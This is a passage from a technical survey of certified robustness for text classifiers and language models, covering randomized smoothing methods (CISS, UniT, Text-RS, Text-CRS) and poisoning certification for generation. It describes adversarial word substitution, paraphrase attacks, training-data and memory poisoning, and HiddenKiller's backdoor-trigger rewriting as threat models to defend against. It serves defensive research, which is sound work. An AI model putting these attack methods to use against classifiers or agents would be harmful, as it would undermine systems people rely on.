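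Other work from 2026 considers different threats. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) deals with random, harmless variation in prompts. It corrects a systematic shift that this variation causes inside the model, which increases the share of examples that can be certified without retraining. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who searches for the worst wording. *SMSR* (2026) applies the masking argument to AI agents that store text between sessions. Its bound concerns the number of poisoned entries among those the agent might retrieve from memory, not the number of changed words.

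### Why a certified label is not a certified answer

So far, all certificates for language models reduce the output to a single label. For GSM8K, Wang and colleagues consider only the final number, and Cheng and colleagues certify only whether the model refuses. A certified decision to comply would not guarantee anything about what the model then writes.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why longer outputs are harder to certify. A model generates one token at a time, and each token depends on those before it. A certificate for the tenth token therefore holds only if the attack leaves the first nine unchanged. Voting on whole answers avoids this dependence but spreads the votes across many answers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰ possible 100-token answers, and two models that agree in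 substance will rarely produce the same one.

The attacker corrupts the training data but not the prompt. The defence splits the data into separate parts, trains a model on each and has the models vote on every token, so one corrupted example affects only one model. Suppose 15 of 20 models vote for "Add", three for "Pipette" and two for "Heat". Each corrupted model can reduce the lead of 12 by two votes, so "Add" is safe against five corrupted examples. The guarantee for a longer passage is only as strong as the guarantee for its weakest token, and no model can generate the next token until the vote on the current one is complete.

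Ghitu and Wicker call this property stability, meaning that no token changes. It is often stricter than necessary, since an answer that begins with "To" instead of "You" may be equally harmless. They therefore define validity, which is easier to guarantee and means that the attacker cannot make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase. If a harmful word has no votes, the attacker must change the votes of eight of the 20 models to make it win, so validity holds against seven corrupted examples.

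The difference is large in experiments with three small language models, with 20 copies of each trained on human preference data. On average, plain voting certified the stability of about the first six tokens against one corrupted example, and half a token or less against nine. Validity held for 20 to 25 tokens against one corrupted example and for eight or nine tokens against nine corrupted examples, although this test ruled out only one specific harmful answer per prompt.

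Validity is more useful when there are few possible outputs. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 copies of a one-billion-parameter model, each on 100 examples, to choose among 150 software tools. In the median test case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running all the copies in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

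None of these guarantees covers a changed prompt, which Ghitu and Wicker leave as an open problem. Random masking would face the same dependence between tokens, and its statistical error would also grow with the number of tokens. If each token's certificate may fail with probability 0.05, the combined guarantee for 20 tokens can be empty, because the allowed failure probabilities add up to 1. Keeping the total at 0.05 would limit each token to 0.0025, which would require more samples per token.

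## Gaussian noise in a learned hidden space

The proofs for SAFER and random masking rely on counting the random versions that two texts share. A vector has infinitely many noisy versions, so a proof for noise on vectors uses distance instead. The closer two vectors are, the more their distributions of noisy versions overlap. CISS (Zhao et al.) applies this to word substitutions by learning a space in which synonyms lie close together.

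### The Gaussian smoothing theorem

The underlying theorem comes from image classification. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add an independent random number to every coordinate of an input x. Each number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, so a larger σ means stronger noise. If the base model gives one class to these noisy inputs with probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed model's prediction stays the same at every point closer to x than

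R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

Distance here means straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate differences. Φ(z) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Since Φ(2) is about 0.977, a vote share of 97.7% gives a radius of 2σ. A share of 84.1% gives σ, and 50% gives zero.

To see why the theorem holds, suppose an attacker shifts x by a vector δ. The whole noise cloud moves with it, which makes some noisy points more likely and others less. The worst possible base model gives the winning label to exactly those points whose likelihood falls the most. For Gaussian noise, the change in likelihood depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst base model therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with the winning label on the side that the attacker is leaving. For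 that side to contain a share p of the original cloud, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the shift, the winning label's share is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. With p = 0.977 and σ = 1, the boundary is 2 units away. A shift of 1 leaves a share of 84.1%, and a shift of 2 leaves exactly half.

This worst case is consistent with the vote share, so no method can prove a larger radius from the vote share alone. SAFER's bound is tight in the same sense.

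The formula assumes that all other votes go to a single rival. If the runner-up has a smaller share p₂, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), which can be positive even when p is below one half. For shares of 45% and 30%, it is 0.20σ. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) warns that confidence intervals for this version need extra care because they involve several interdependent quantities. CISS uses the simpler formula for its certificates.

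### A space in which synonyms are close

The theorem requires a numerical distance between inputs, but words themselves have none. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the main obstacles to smoothing language models. Embeddings provide a distance, but synonyms may be far apart, and the shifts from substituting words add up over a text. If each of 100 words can move by 1, the whole text can move by √100 = 10. Protecting against a shift this large requires strong noise, which may hide the text's meaning along with the attack.

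CISS therefore adds Gaussian noise later, to a vector of hidden features s(X) that a shallow convolutional network, the encoder, computes from a text X. A second convolutional network, the decoder, turns the noisy features into input for BERT, which predicts the label.

The certificate also requires the maximum substitution distance R̂, an upper bound on how far synonyms can move s(X). Interval bound propagation supplies a lower limit ℓᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for each feature sᵢ over all texts in A(X). The farthest that all the features together could move is then at most

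R̂ = √( Σᵢ max(uᵢ − sᵢ, sᵢ − ℓᵢ)² ).

Suppose there are two features. One has the value 0.5 and can range from 0.2 to 0.7, and the other has the value 1.0 and can range from 0.9 to 1.4. The largest shifts are 0.3 and 0.4, so R̂ = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. R̂ may overestimate the true distance, since perhaps no text shifts both features this far at once.

If R̂ is at most R, every allowed text has its features inside the region where the prediction cannot change. One can also write this condition as a required vote share:

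p ≥ Φ(R̂/σ).

At σ = 1, the example needs 69.1% of the votes. An R̂ of 1 would require 84.1%, and an R̂ of 3 would require 99.87%.

This arrangement avoids the problem that made IBP useless on BERT, because the intervals only have to pass through the shallow encoder. BERT comes after the noise, and the smoothing theorem holds for any network placed there.

### Training both distances at once

Zhao and colleagues train the encoder and the classifier together. For a text with correct label y, the loss is

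average over noise n of −log f_y(s(X) + n) + γ · max(0, R̂ − R + m),

where f_y is the probability that the classifier gives to y. The first term is cross-entropy on noisy features, and the second penalises any text whose radius R doesn't exceed R̂ by at least the margin m. With their settings of γ = 4 and m = 1, a text with R̂ = 1.5 and R = 1.2 adds 4 × 1.3 = 5.2 to the loss. Training can reduce the penalty by moving synonyms closer together, which lowers R̂, or by making the votes more lopsided, which raises R. Once R̂ is 0.5 and R is 1.8, the penalty is zero.

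Zhai, Dan and colleagues (*MACER*, 2020) had trained image classifiers with a similar penalty, using a fixed target radius in place of R̂. Gradient descent cannot optimise a count of votes, because the count usually stays the same when the weights change slightly. Zhai and colleagues therefore replaced the votes with the network's average class probabilities and proved that the same radius formula holds for those. They cut the penalty off at a maximum radius because Φ⁻¹ is so steep near 0 and 1 that maximising the radius without a limit makes the gradients explode. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, training on noisy images alone gave an average certified radius of 0.416 at σ = 0.25, and their method raised it to 0.556.

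MACER penalises only inputs that the smoothed model classifies correctly, whereas the CISS loss covers every text. When the classifier is confidently wrong, f_y is close to 0, where Φ⁻¹ is steep and the cut-off doesn't help. Zhao and colleagues probably reduce this problem by training with cross-entropy alone until it converges and then phasing in the penalty. They draw only one noisy copy of each text per training step, which makes R a rough estimate. On CIFAR-10, Zhai and colleagues got better certified accuracy at every radius with 16 copies than with one.

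If γ ≥ 1/m, the average loss is at least the share of texts without a certificate. An uncertified text is either misclassified, in which case R is zero or negative, or has an R no larger than R̂. In both cases R̂ − R + m is at least m, so the text adds at least γm ≥ 1 to the total loss. An average loss of 0.1 would therefore mean that at most 10% of the training texts are uncertified. This argument assumes an exact R based on average probabilities, but training uses one noisy copy and the final certificate uses votes.

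Zhao and colleagues tested how much γ and m affect certified accuracy. The figures are percentages from a procedure that uses less compute, with 300 noise samples per text and 95% confidence.

| γ | m | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 73.38 | 48.13 |
| 2 | 1 | 89.72 | 71.20 |
| 4 | 1 | 90.47 | 75.25 |
| 8 | 1 | 90.15 | 74.37 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 81.70 | 66.40 |
| 4 | 0 | 89.65 | 70.26 |
| 4 | 2 | 90.33 | 75.20 |

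They take these results as support for the condition γ ≥ 1/m, since the two weakest settings violate it. But γ = 4 with m = 0 also violates it and performs almost as well as γ = 2 with m = 1, which satisfies it. A simpler explanation is that training needs a strong enough penalty. At m = −0.5 the penalty stops while R is still half a unit short of R̂, so some texts that cannot get a certificate go unpenalized.

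### Why the noise level hardly matters

For images, choosing σ involves a tradeoff between accuracy and robustness. Cohen and colleagues' classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, had 67% clean accuracy at σ = 0.25, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.0, but only those with stronger noise could certify large radii. With CISS, σ had almost no effect. Certified accuracy on Yelp was 90.30% at σ = 0.5, 90.47% at 1, 90.43% at 2 and 90.14% at 4.

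Zhao and colleagues explain that the encoder adapts to the noise during training. Unlike pixel values, which have a fixed scale, hidden features can have any scale the encoder learns. If σ doubles, the encoder can double all its features and the decoder can halve its input. BERT then receives the same signal as before, and both R and R̂ double, so the same texts get a certificate. Only the ratio of R̂ to σ affects the required vote share. The ablation therefore shows that training finds a suitable scale for the features, but it doesn't show that the amount of noise relative to the signal is unimportant.

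Rescaling the features alone cannot make a text certifiable. Suppose the features of a positive and a negative review lie 6 units apart, with a flat boundary halfway between them, and synonyms can move either review by up to 4. The radius is 3, which is less than 4, so the certificate fails. Halving all features reduces the radius to 1.5 and halves R̂ to 2, so the certificate still fails. The encoder has to shrink the differences between synonyms while keeping the differences between positive and negative reviews. It cannot map all texts to the same point, because cross-entropy would be high.

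This training may need a lot of data. Ye, Yin and colleagues got it to work only on datasets with more than 100,000 training texts, so they compared their method with CISS only on Yelp and AG News. However, Zhao and colleagues report results on IMDB, which is well below that size.

### Certifying a text

The certification procedure follows that of Cohen and colleagues, with R̂ as an additional input:

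1. Pass the text through the encoder and compute R̂ from the interval bounds.
2. Draw 50 noisy copies of the features and note which class BERT predicts most often.
3. Draw 30,000 new copies and count the votes for that class.
4. Calculate the lowest vote share p that is still plausible at 99.9% confidence.
5. Certify the text if p is above one half and σΦ⁻¹(p) is at least R̂. Otherwise, abstain.

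Steps 2 and 3 use separate copies because a class that led in one sample by chance would tend to have an inflated share in that sample.

With this procedure, Zhao and colleagues certified 90.58% of Yelp test texts and 76.45% of IMDB reviews, more than with SAFER or interval training. As a check, they attacked the model with ASCC, the search that ASCC-defense uses in training, and converted the results back into words. Accuracy under this attack was 91.72% on Yelp and 78.29% on IMDB. Ignoring a small sampling error, true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified and attacked figures, which are less than two points apart on each dataset.

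A deployed model can still abstain on a certified text. The certificate concerns the exact majority vote over all possible noise, but the model estimates that vote from a sample and abstains when the leading classes are too close. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this by shifting an input almost as far as the certified radius, which may leave the correct class with barely more than half the votes. A stricter condition would prevent most of these abstentions. For example, if σΦ⁻¹(p) exceeds R̂ by at least 0.25σ, the correct class keeps about 60% of the votes after any allowed substitution.

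### The ceiling set by sampling

Even a perfectly robust model gets a limited radius, because a finite sample cannot prove a vote share of 100%. If the true share is p, the probability that n independent votes all agree is pⁿ. With an allowed error probability α, a unanimous vote rules out only those values of p for which pⁿ is below α. The lower bound is therefore α^(1/n), and the largest radius one can certify is

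R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

For n = 30,000 and α = 0.001, R_max is about 3.5σ. Ye, Yin and colleagues used 9,000 samples at the same confidence because of limited computing power, which lowers R_max to about 3.17σ. R_max grows very slowly with more samples. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 unanimous votes, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

If R̂ is above 3.5σ, a vote of 30,000 samples cannot certify the text. This limit rarely seems to stop CISS from certifying a text. With 300 samples at 95% confidence, the limit drops to 2.33σ, but certified accuracy fell by only 0.11 points on Yelp and 1.2 points on IMDB. Most certified texts must therefore have an R̂ below 2.33σ.

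*Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly shrinks the certified radius by about 20% for image classifiers. The loss can be greater when the votes are unanimous. At 99.9% confidence, cutting the number of samples from 30,000 to 3,000 lowers the largest radius that can be certified by 19%, and cutting it to 300 lowers that radius by 43%.

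CISS only needs to check whether R is at least R̂, which is known before the vote. When R̂ = σ, 40 unanimous votes are enough to establish this at 99.9% confidence. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) develops tests for this kind of yes-or-no question. The tests use confidence sequences, which remain valid however often one checks the count, so sampling can stop as soon as the answer is clear.

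### The causal interpretation

Zhao and colleagues present CISS as a method of causal inference. In their account, a text's style can be correlated with its label without determining that label. Professional film reviewers, for instance, may use more jargon and also judge films more harshly. A classifier could learn to treat jargon as a sign of a negative review, and an attacker could exploit this by adding jargon to a positive one.

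To remove this correlation, they want the model to predict the label as if someone had set the text independently of the author's style. Causal inference writes this as

p(y | do(x)) = ∫ p(y | x, n) p(n) dn,

where n stands for style. The formula averages predictions over styles, just as a smoothed model averages them over noise. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the Gaussian noise stand for style and the base model for p(y | x, n). *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, likewise describes the noise as smoothing out an effect that attackers could exploit.

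The certificate doesn't depend on the causal account. Its proof requires that the defender draws Gaussian noise of the stated strength, that R̂ is a valid upper bound and that the votes are independent samples. The loss also makes sense without the causal account, as a combination of MACER's penalty and interval bounds. The account does matter for the claim that noise in a hidden space should also help against attacks for which the defender has no list of substitutions. That argument works only if Gaussian noise resembles real variation in style, and the theorem provides no evidence that it does.

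### Paraphrases and edits outside the certificate

Zhao and colleagues tested that claim with two attacks that CISS had not seen in training. The paraphrase attack uses HiddenKiller, which changes a sentence's grammatical structure. HiddenKiller was designed for planting hidden triggers in training data. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) describes how it rewrites text into a rare sentence structure while preserving its meaning. Zhao and colleagues strengthened it with irrelevant sentences and word substitutions. Their editing attack repeats, replaces and deletes words, with an edit distance of 10 on Yelp and 50 on IMDB, and they combined it with word substitutions too. These are the resulting accuracies in percent:

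| Dataset and attack | CISS | Interval training | SAFER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, paraphrase | 80.7 | 73.7 | 67.1 |
| Yelp, editing | 83.1 | 75.3 | 69.0 |
| IMDB, paraphrase | 74.4 | 67.7 | 66.4 |
| IMDB, editing | 74.3 | 67.1 | 66.2 |

CISS leads the next-best method by about seven points in every row, but it had about the same lead in certified accuracy against word substitutions alone on both datasets. The lead carries over to the new attacks without growing, which weakly supports the idea that hidden-space noise also removes other effects of style.

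The table's caption calls these figures certified accuracy against word substitution, while the abstract calls the 80.7% empirical robustness. Either way, no certificate covers paraphrasing or editing, because R̂ comes from synonym lists for fixed positions in the text. If an attacker deletes the second word, every later word moves forward one place, and the features can move farther than R̂ allows. Zhang, Hong and colleagues list CISS as certifying substitutions but not reordering, insertion or deletion. The smoothing theorem still covers any paraphrase whose features lie within R of the original's, but one would have to check each paraphrase separately.

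## Gaussian noise on word embeddings and a framework for both kinds of training

CISS adds noise after an encoder has processed the words, so it has to estimate how far synonyms can move the hidden features. Its interval bounds tend to overestimate that distance, and any overestimate raises the vote share that a certificate requires. In UniT, Ye, Yin and colleagues add the noise one step earlier, to the word embeddings, where the distance can be calculated exactly. The same pipeline can also train on replaced words, as SAFER does.

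### One pipeline, two kinds of perturbation

UniT keeps BERT's structure. Write x for the embedding table of a text with n words, and z for the single vector that the transformer layers pass to the final classifier. Only the input to the transformer layers differs between the two kinds of training:

- In discrete training, which Ye, Yin and colleagues call Type I, the input is the embedding table of a text with randomly replaced words.
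- In continuous training, or Type II, the input is x + δ, where δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the n × 768 coordinates.

The framework unifies the two kinds of training only loosely. The discrete and continuous versions share an architecture and most of a loss function, but each needs its own training run and produces its own kind of proof. Because BERT looks up the embeddings of replaced words anyway, the discrete version is SAFER with a different training loss, and it uses SAFER's condition for a certificate. The continuous version differs more from its predecessor, CISS, because it drops the encoder, decoder and interval bounds.

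### The exact distance to the farthest text

Let u(w) be the embedding of word w. Replacing wᵢ with w′ᵢ changes only row i of the table, so the squared distance between the original and the altered text is a sum with one term per word:

‖x′ − x‖² = Σᵢ ‖u(w′ᵢ) − u(wᵢ)‖².

The attacker chooses each word separately, so this sum is largest when every term is as large as possible. If vᵢ is the distance from wᵢ to the farthest word in its synonym set, the maximum substitution distance is

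R̂ = √(v₁² + … + vₙ²).

The attacker can reach exactly this distance by choosing the farthest synonym at every position. CISS can't use such a sum because its encoder mixes neighbouring words, so the effect of one replacement depends on the others. UniT doesn't need IBP because it adds the noise directly to the word embeddings, which come from a table lookup.

As in CISS, a certificate requires the leading class to have a vote share p of at least Φ(R̂/σ). For a text with fifty words that can each move by 0.3, R̂ = √(50 × 0.09) ≈ 2.12, so at σ = 1 the leading class needs about 98.3% of the votes.

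With 200 such words, R̂ is 4.24 and the required share is about 99.999%. With 9,000 samples, Ye, Yin and colleagues can prove a radius of at most 3.17, which covers up to 111 words of this kind. The 30,000 samples used for CISS would raise that limit only to 136. A larger σ lowers the required share. At σ = 2, the share for 200 words is again 98.3%, but BERT then has to classify the text under twice as much noise.

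Even at σ = 1, the noise moves each word's 768-coordinate embedding by about √768 ≈ 28, more than ninety times the synonym distance in the example. A classifier can still work because the noise has a random direction, so its size is only about 1 along any single direction that matters for the label. The classifier can also combine evidence from many words.

Continuous training also includes the CISS penalty, with the same settings, for texts whose R doesn't exceed R̂ by a margin. This penalty can pull synonyms together if the embeddings are trained with the rest of the network. When the embeddings are frozen, R̂ is fixed for each text and only R can improve.

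### The ball around the text

Although R̂ is exact, a certificate covers the whole ball of that radius, which contains far more than the reachable texts. In the fifty-word example, each word in a reachable text moves by at most 0.3. The ball also contains points where one word moves by 2.1, seven times the distance to its farthest synonym, and the other 49 do not move.

Suppose the embeddings of "great" and "terrible" are 1.5 apart. A certificate for a review containing "great" then also proves that the smoothed model gives the same label when "terrible" replaces it. That may be reasonable for a review that repeats its opinion in several sentences. But if the correct label depends on that one word, a smoothed model that labels both versions correctly can't have a certificate for either.

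Describing the reachable texts more precisely would not help as long as the proof uses only the vote share. One reachable text lies at distance R̂, and the worst-case model with a flat boundary can misclassify that text whenever the share is below Φ(R̂/σ).

### The decoupled regularization loss

Both kinds of certificate depend on one class winning the vote by a wide margin. SAFER trains for this margin with cross-entropy on perturbed texts, which corrects the network as a whole. Ye, Yin and colleagues add separate terms for the feature extractor and the final classifier, and call the result the decoupled regularization (DR) loss.

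The term for the feature extractor is ‖z′ − z‖, the distance between the vectors for the perturbed and the original text. Keeping this distance small limits how much a perturbation can change the final classifier's margin between two classes. The classifier is a single linear layer, so the margin can change by at most ‖z′ − z‖ times the distance between the two classes' weight vectors.

The term for the final classifier is

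−max(0, M(z + ε)),

where M is the score of the correct class minus the highest rival score, and ε is weak Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The minus sign means that training lowers the loss by widening the margin. For a misclassified text the term is zero, which leaves the correction to cross-entropy. The noise ε plays no part in certification.

The full loss is

cross-entropy + β · max(ξ, ‖z′ − z‖ − α · max(0, M(z + ε))),

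with α = 0.7, β = 1 and ξ = 0.6. If a perturbation moves z by 1.5 and the margin is 1, the added term is 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8. Once the distance falls to 1.3, the term reaches its floor of 0.6 and stops influencing training. The loss thus tolerates a shift of 0.6 plus 0.7 times the margin, so a text far from the decision boundary may move farther than one close to it.

On IMDB, the new loss cut the average distance between z′ and z from 1.752 to 0.382. The average change in the margin was small with either loss (−0.060 for cross-entropy and −0.032 for DR), but the variance of that change fell from 0.877 to 0.282. The drop in variance probably matters more for certification, because a vote flips when a particular set of replacements changes the margin a lot, and large changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average.

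### Results with replaced words

For discrete training, Ye, Yin and colleagues compared the DR loss with cross-entropy and with two losses from adversarial training. PGD uses a gradient search to find the most harmful perturbations it can and trains on them, and TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed inputs. All four models use BERT and SAFER's certificate. The figures are certified accuracy in percent.

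| Loss | IMDB | SST2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (SAFER) | 85.36 | 91.65 | 97.19 | 93.78 |
| PGD | 87.52 | 90.28 | 97.86 | 93.98 |
| TRADES | 86.80 | 90.44 | 97.56 | 93.96 |
| DR (UniT) | 89.04 | 93.02 | 97.87 | 94.31 |

DR is best on all four datasets, though it leads PGD on Yelp by only 0.01 percentage points. Its largest gain is 3.68 points over SAFER on IMDB, which amounts to 46 reviews if the test used 1,250 reviews, as SAFER's original test did. Nearly all the IMDB percentages are consistent with a test of that size.

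Ye, Yin and colleagues also tested the parts of the loss separately on IMDB:

| Terms added to cross-entropy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| none | 85.36 |
| difference between the two sets of class scores | 86.64 |
| classifier term only | 85.92 |
| feature term only | 88.08 |
| feature term and classifier term | 89.04 |
| both, with the margin measured at z′ instead of z + ε | 85.76 |

Most of the gain comes from the feature term. The classifier term adds about one more point, which is roughly the statistical error for a sample of this size. The loss is somewhat sensitive to its settings. Changing the standard deviation of ε from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered certified accuracy to 86.96%, and doubling β lowered it to 83.60%, below plain cross-entropy. If the team chose the settings on the same reviews, the 89.04% figure is slightly too high.

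The same table lists UniT's clean accuracy as 87.87%, which is lower than its certified accuracy. Certified accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy for the same model on the same reviews, because every certified text is also correctly classified. The clean figure may come from the full test set or from the base model without voting.

Under TextBugger, an attack that changes characters as well as words, the DR-trained model kept 72.7% accuracy on IMDB, compared with 62.0% for PGD and 57.8% for TRADES. The 72.7% is consistent with the higher certified accuracy because TextBugger isn't limited to the synonym sets that the certificate covers.

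### Results with Gaussian noise

Continuous training is compared with CISS. The DR loss also works when used in CISS, which helps separate the effect of the loss from the effect of moving the noise to the embeddings.

| Method | Yelp, certified accuracy | AG News, certified accuracy | Yelp, certification ratio | AG News, certification ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISS | 88.60 | 82.47 | 94.37 | 94.48 |
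| CISS with DR loss | 89.22 | 82.93 | 95.15 | 94.86 |
| UniT | 91.24 | 84.32 | 97.21 | 98.71 |

About three quarters of the improvement on each dataset appears only with the move to embedding space. Ye, Yin and colleagues attribute this part to the exact R̂, but UniT also lacks CISS's encoder and decoder, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The clean accuracy implied by these figures is about 93.9% on Yelp for both UniT and CISS. On AG News it is lower for UniT (85.4%) than for CISS (87.3%), but UniT certifies almost all of the news texts it classifies correctly.

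UniT's discrete version scores much higher than its continuous version on the same two datasets, with 97.87% against 91.24% on Yelp and 94.31% against 84.32% on AG News. But the discrete test follows SAFER, with 5,000 random versions of each sampled text and 99% confidence, while the continuous test follows CISS, with the whole test set and 99.9% confidence. These differences alone seem unlikely to explain the ten-point gap on AG News. Strong noise in every embedding coordinate probably destroys more of a text's meaning than replacing its words with synonyms does.

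### Gaps in the proof and the training

The theorem behind the continuous version states that h, the base model's prediction, stays the same for every allowed substitution, but the Gaussian smoothing theorem proves this only for the majority vote. For example, a base model could classify every point in embedding space correctly except the exact point for "This film was good". Random noise has no chance of hitting that point, so the vote for "This movie was great" is unanimous and the certified radius is as large as sampling allows. Yet the base model misclassifies the altered text, "This film was good". The certification and prediction procedures use votes, so this error affects the statement of the theorem but not the reported percentages.

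Tokenization is a more practical problem, because the formula for R̂ assumes one embedding per word but BERT splits rare words into several tokens. In Ye, Yin and colleagues' example of an altered review, "movie" becomes "cinematographic". If a synonym takes up two tokens where the original took one, the table gains a row and every later word moves down one row. Comparing the two tables row by row then pairs different words, so the distance can be far larger than R̂.

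One could avoid this by removing such synonyms from the list, averaging the embeddings of a word's tokens, or reserving several rows for each word. The first would shrink the set of attacks the certificate covers, and the other two would change BERT's input. Ye, Yin and colleagues don't specify a rule, and their proof as written holds only for substitutions that don't change the number of tokens.

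Their difficulty with continuous training on smaller datasets, such as IMDB, may come more from the training procedure than from the amount of data. In the Text-CRS experiments, Zhang, Hong and colleagues trained BERT on IMDB with Gaussian noise on its embeddings. With noise of σ = 1.5, the model reached 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 84% when they started from a model already trained with weak noise (σ = 0.1).

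Ye, Yin and colleagues suggest that UniT could extend to large language models. The discrete version could certify a model that users can only query, as SAFER does. The continuous version needs access to the input embeddings, so it cannot be used on models available only through a text interface.

The paper by Ye, Yin and colleagues has had little follow-up. Stony Brook University's page for it lists two citations in Scopus, a database of academic literature, and newer methods use other approaches. CluCERT, by Wang, Jin and colleagues, changes words instead of vectors, and Bouri and Saoud limit how fast the network's output can change.

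### Text-RS and a separate noise level for each word

UniT uses the same standard deviation σ for every word's noise, although some words have closer synonyms than others. Text-RS, the method in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024), sets σ separately for each word. It starts with the distance between the word and the farthest of its five nearest synonyms, and learns during training how much to reduce it.

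With a separate σᵢ for each word, the condition for a certificate against a single rival class becomes

√( Σᵢ (vᵢ/σᵢ)² ) ≤ Φ⁻¹(p).

Suppose a text has ten replaceable words, one of which can move by 0.9 and the other nine by 0.1 each. With σ = 0.5 for every word, the left side is 1.90 and the leading class needs 97.1% of the votes. With σ = 0.9 for the vulnerable word and 0.3 for the others, the left side is 1.41 and the leading class needs only 92.1%, even though the total variance of the noise is about a third lower.

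Zhang, Yao and colleagues use a simpler version of this condition, which requires σᵢ ≥ √d · vᵢ/Φ⁻¹(p) for each word when the attacker replaces d words. Their theorem defines d as the number of replaced words divided by n, the length of the text, but the proof holds only if d is the number itself. The printed definition would make the lower bound on σᵢ too small by a factor of √n.

A deeper problem is that the proof assumes the same noise levels for the original and the altered text. In Text-RS, the level depends on the word, so replacing "great" with "good" changes the strength of the noise as well as its centre. Even a small change in strength is easy to detect in many dimensions. The word vectors in the convolutional network have 300 coordinates, so noise with σ = 1 almost always has a length close to 17.3, and noise with σ = 1.2 a length close to 20.8. A worst-case base model could distinguish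 the two nearly every time and classify them differently. The certificate would be valid if all synonyms of a word shared one noise level, but because synonyms form chains, much of the vocabulary would then need the same level.

The training loss adds two terms to the usual classification loss. One keeps the outputs for noisy and clean embeddings close together, much like UniT's feature term but at the end of the network. The other pulls synonyms together and pushes unrelated words apart, as EIBC does. With the convolutional network on IMDB, accuracy under a genetic attack rose with each addition:

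| Training and prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under genetic attack |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 88.8 | 7.3 |
| ordinary network, noise only when predicting | 78.4 | 65.3 |
| training with fixed noise levels | 85.1 | 67.2 |
| training with learned noise levels | 85.6 | 78.1 |
| learned levels and synonym term | 86.7 | 82.3 |

The jump from 7.3% to 65.3% is a reason for caution because the network did not change. As with RanMASK, voting may only be depriving the attack of a useful signal.

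With BERT on IMDB, Text-RS kept between 37.8% and 40.5% accuracy under three attacks that use a language model to propose changes, while RanMASK kept between 33.2% and 36.8%. Zhang, Yao and colleagues report no certified accuracy for any model. Their "certified prediction" is a statistical test of whether the most common label really leads the vote, not whether the lead is large enough to survive the listed substitutions.

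### Text-CRS and four kinds of noise

CISS, UniT and Text-RS all compare two texts position by position, so inserting one word near the beginning of a text can defeat the proof. Text-CRS covers substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion, with a different kind of noise for each:

| Attack | Random perturbation | Quantity that the radius limits |
|---|---|---|
| substitution | synonyms, with closer ones more likely | sum of the synonyms' ranks |
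| reordering | shuffling within groups of positions | total number of places that words move |
| insertion | full shuffle and Gaussian noise on the embeddings | straight-line distance between embeddings |
| deletion | full shuffle and random removal of embeddings | number of deleted words |

For substitution, Zhang, Hong and colleagues rank each word's synonyms by similarity and make the probability of drawing one fall by a constant factor with each step down the ranking. If the factor is e^(−ε), the leading class has share p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the certified radius is

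max( ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε), −ln(1 − p₁ + p₂) / ε ).

At ε = 0.1, if the top class gets 99% of the votes and the runner-up gets 1%, this gives about 39. An attacker could then replace 39 words with their closest synonym, or nine words with their fourth-closest, without changing the prediction.

The proof treats ranks as positions on a line, so that the second synonym of a word's third synonym would be the word's own fifth synonym. Real synonym lists don't have this property. For example, "superb" may be near the top of the list for "excellent" but absent from the list for "good". If an attacker replaces "good" with "excellent", the defender can draw "superb", which it could not have drawn before, and the formula has no term for this. SAFER accounts for such words with its overlap q_X.

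The treatment of insertion is more useful for UniT's problems. Zhang, Hong and colleagues pad every text to a fixed length with zero embeddings and shuffle all positions at random before classification, so it doesn't matter where the attacker inserts a word. If the text has room, the new word replaces one padding vector, and the distance is the norm of the new word's embedding. The Gaussian theorem then applies as in UniT. A synonym that splits into two tokens would count as a substitution plus an insertion, which closes the gap in UniT's proof but increases the distance.

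A classifier that sees only shuffled text cannot distinguish "not good but bad" from "not bad but good", but shuffling has little effect on accuracy on these datasets. With reordering noise, BERT's certified accuracy on IMDB was between 91.8% and 92.4%, about the same as its ordinary accuracy of 91.5%. Insertion noise lowered accuracy more, with certified accuracy falling from 90.8% at σ = 0.5 to 84.0% at σ = 1.5.

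These percentages count a text as certified if its leading label provably has more than half the votes, however small the resulting radius. CISS and UniT use a much stricter test, in which the radius must reach R̂. Zhang, Hong and colleagues measured the distances between embeddings, using 65,713 words. In BERT's frozen embedding space, only about 53% of moves from a word to one of its five nearest neighbours fall within a radius of 2. At σ = 1.5 and with their 100,000 samples, the largest provable radius is about 5.7, enough for eight words that each move by 2. If distances in UniT's embeddings are similar, its certification ratio of 97% on Yelp would require either much stronger noise or training that moves synonyms closer together.

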